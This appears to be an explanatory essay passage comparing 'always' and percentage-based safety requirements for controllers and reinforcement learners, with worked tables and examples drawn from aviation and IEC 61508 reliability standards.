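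Controllers use up their allowance of violations only if violations help them reach their goal. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, points out that a learner within its safety budget can often still get more reward by refining its strategy, without becoming less safe. Similarly, in the example with the two procedures, if the safe procedure finished the task more often than the risky one, the best strategy would never fail, whatever the limit.

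Another response is to control how the budget is used while the system runs. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a learner can meet its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. It proposes limiting how much of the budget each action may use, based on the remaining budget, the remaining time and the situation. A rule that ignores the situation can fail badly. Suppose the limit is the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining steps, and each violation uses 1 unit of the budget. With a budget of 25 and 1,000 steps, the limit starts at 0.025, and the rule forbids violations until 25 steps remain. The limit then reaches 1, and the rule permits a violation at every remaining step.

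### Four runs and four requirements

The next table applies four requirements to four runs. The third requires frequency 1, and the last is the window bound of at most one violation in any ten positions.

| Run | Always good | Good 90% of the time | Good with frequency 1 | At most 1 violation in any 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One violation in every ten positions, evenly spaced | violated | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
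| Violations at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, … | violated | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| A million bad positions, then none | violated | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| A single catastrophe | violated | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

The 90% requirement accepts all four runs. The frequency-1 requirement rejects only the first run, which is the most regular, and accepts the run with a million bad positions. The window bound rejects the second and third runs at their second violation, so a monitor could report the breach immediately.

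The run with a single catastrophe satisfies every requirement except "always". A stricter percentage does not rule it out, because the run already has frequency 1. A longer window does not rule it out either, as long as the window allows at least one violation. If each violation in the first run were a collision, that run would contain infinitely many collisions and still satisfy both the 90% requirement and the window bound.

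### When "always" has probability 0

The main argument in favour of percentages is that systems with chance often cannot meet strict guarantees, as Forejt and colleagues note.

Suppose a controller acts 100 times per second, and each step fails with a probability of at least one in a million, whatever the controller does. The probability that it runs without failure is at most 69.8% for an hour, at most 0.02% for a day, and 0 for an infinite run. As with window bounds, "always" therefore gives the same score to a controller that fails once in a million steps and one that fails once in a hundred. The long-run shares of good steps, 99.9999% and 99%, show which controller is better.

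One reply is to bound the probability of failure over a finite time. The next table gives such bounds for one hour, or 360,000 steps, assuming that failures are independent and last one step each.

| Chance of failure per step | Probability of "always good" | Probability of an hour without failure | Long-run share of good steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | practically 0 | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 0 | 69.8% | 99.9999% |
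| 1 in 100 million | 0 | 99.64% | 99.999999% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0 | 99.9964% | 99.99999999% |

The probability of failure within one hour also ranks the controllers, and it shows the risk more clearly than the share does. The controller with a share of 99.9999% has a 30% chance of failing in that time. "No failure in the first hour" is also a safety property, so a monitor can report a breach.

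A finite horizon also has weaknesses. A controller can postpone something risky but necessary, such as maintenance, until the hour is over. After a first failure, the requirement is broken, so a controller designed only to meet it gains nothing by avoiding a second. A percentage requirement still applies after a failure, so it makes sense to use both requirements. A designer can also require a low probability of failure in every hour, whatever happened before.

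The other reply is to keep "always" for grave events and use percentages for tolerable ones, as in

G (not *collision*) and G≥0.95 *met*

The first part is a safety property and the second a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so such a division always exists in principle. A monitor can check for collisions, and the algorithm by Forejt and colleagues can handle the combined formula.

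This approach also shows how much ruling out a grave event reduces the share of finished tasks. In the example with the two procedures, a ban on failures lowered that share from 16.7% to 13.0%. The designer can then decide whether the additional tasks justify the failures. But if even the safe procedure had a tiny chance of failing, "always" would again have probability 0 for every controller that keeps working. The designer would then have to combine both replies, limiting the probability of a grave event over a finite time and using a percentage for everything else.

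### Permanent damage and momentary labels

Whether a percentage allows a catastrophe also depends on what the labels in the model mean. Suppose a robot can suffer irreparable damage, and the label *damaged* holds at every position from then on. The long-run share of undamaged positions is 1 if the damage never happens and 0 if it does. So for this robot, G≥0.01 (not *damaged*) means the same as G (not *damaged*), as it would with any other positive percentage.

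This also qualifies the first premise. Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness covers all sequences of states, including those that the system cannot produce. In some of these sequences the robot recovers. A monitor that is given the information that the damage is permanent can rule them out and report a breach of G≥0.01 as soon as the damage happens.

The result changes if the label marks only the moment of the accident, or if someone repairs the robot. The next table shows this for an accident at position 1,000.

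| Label | After the accident | Bad positions | G≥0.9 (not labelled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| marks the damaged state | no repair | all from 1,000 on | violated |
| marks the moment of the accident | no repair | one | satisfied |
| marks the damaged state | repair after 500 positions | 500 | satisfied |

In the third case, accidents may continue forever. If the robot works for 10,000 positions on average between a repair and the next accident, it is undamaged 95.2% of the time.

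The logic requires infinite runs, so a run that ends in a catastrophe has to be extended. Alpern and Schneider extend a finite run by repeating its last state forever. If that state is a wreck labeled *damaged*, a percentage requirement detects it. In reinforcement learning, the run usually just stops. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* defines an episode as ending when the environment terminates it or time runs out, and the budget covers only the costs up to that point. If a crash ends the episode and costs 1, it uses as much of the budget as a single step above the speed limit, and it prevents all further costs. Losing future rewards may deter the learner from crashing, but the safety budget does not.

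A modeller can make a momentary label permanent by adding to the state a bit that is set at the first accident and never reset. Requiring this bit to be unset at any positive percentage of positions then means requiring that no accident ever happens.

However, percentages have no advantage over "always" when labels are permanent. If every controller has at least a one in a million chance of causing permanent damage at each step, the damage eventually happens with probability 1, and the long-run share of undamaged positions is 0. A percentage can rank controllers only if the system recovers from its failures. For permanent damage, a designer needs the probability of damage within a finite time or the expected time until damage.

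### Availability and safety in engineering

Engineers who build dependable systems treat the share of time a system works and the avoidance of catastrophes as separate requirements. Avižienis and colleagues define availability as readiness for correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A train that never leaves the station is safe but unavailable. Engineers can also rate the severity of a failure differently for each attribute, by the length of the outage for availability and by whether it endangers human lives for safety.

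"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" defines a dependable system as one that avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. Developers sort failures by severity and usually set a maximum acceptable probability for each level. Even safety requirements need such probabilities, because faults are unavoidable and no system is totally safe. This supports the argument that "always" is too strict, but it does not support using a single percentage for all failures.

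Civil aviation follows this scheme. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on aircraft systems from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, requires major failure conditions to be "remote", hazardous ones "extremely remote" and catastrophic ones "extremely improbable". Sofema (2024), a training company, gives an average of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as the upper limit for a catastrophic condition. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this limit from the goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all systems of an aircraft together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that can cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion hours.

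One could read this limit as a requirement that 99.9999999% of flight hours be free of the condition, but it differs from G≥p in two ways. First, the FAA averages over a finite period. It divides the expected number of occurrences during the operating life of all aircraft of a type by their total flight hours. If a type flies 50 million hours, a limit of 10⁻⁹ allows 0.05 expected occurrences of each condition. Under G≥p, the same type could crash on every flight for the first 50 million hours, as long as enough of its later flight hours were free of crashes.

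The second difference is a rule that does not depend on probabilities. Designers must assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely, and must ensure that its failure would not be catastrophic. The FAA began assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982, as aircraft systems became more complex, and intended them to supplement engineering judgment rather than replace it.

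IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, applies percentages to protective functions, such as a valve that closes when a tank is about to overflow. According to the *IEC61508 Guide*, a hazard analysis determines what such a function must do, and a risk assessment determines how reliably it must do it. The standard has four levels of reliability, called safety integrity levels. The next table shows their limits, as listed in the guide from the equipment manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs.

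| Level | Probability of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Part 5 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), describes several methods for choosing a level. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that the required probability depends on how often the function is needed and which hazard rate is tolerable. Suppose the tank would overflow once in 10 years without the valve, and the operator tolerates one overflow in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, a probability of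 0.002, which corresponds to level 2.

Here a percentage does express part of a safety requirement. A failed valve causes no harm unless the tank is also too full. The valve's probability of failure when needed resembles the conditional frequency of Tomita and colleagues, which counts only requests. Years without requests therefore don't improve the valve's score, whereas they would with an implication under G≥p.

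The calculation is valid only if the valve's failures are independent of the moments when the tank needs it. If a power cut stops both the valve and the pump that empties the tank, the valve fails just when the tank needs it, and the overflow rate may be far higher than once in 5,000 years. For this reason, the FAA counts several failures as one unless someone can show that they are independent.

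Averages over time can hide the same problem. For rarely needed functions, the standards use the average probability of failing when needed, as researchers at NTNU, a Norwegian university, point out. Maintenance that puts the valve out of service for 8.8 hours a year adds 0.001 to this average. It adds no risk if the tank is empty at the time, but if the operators always service the valve while filling the tank, the true risk is much higher than the average.
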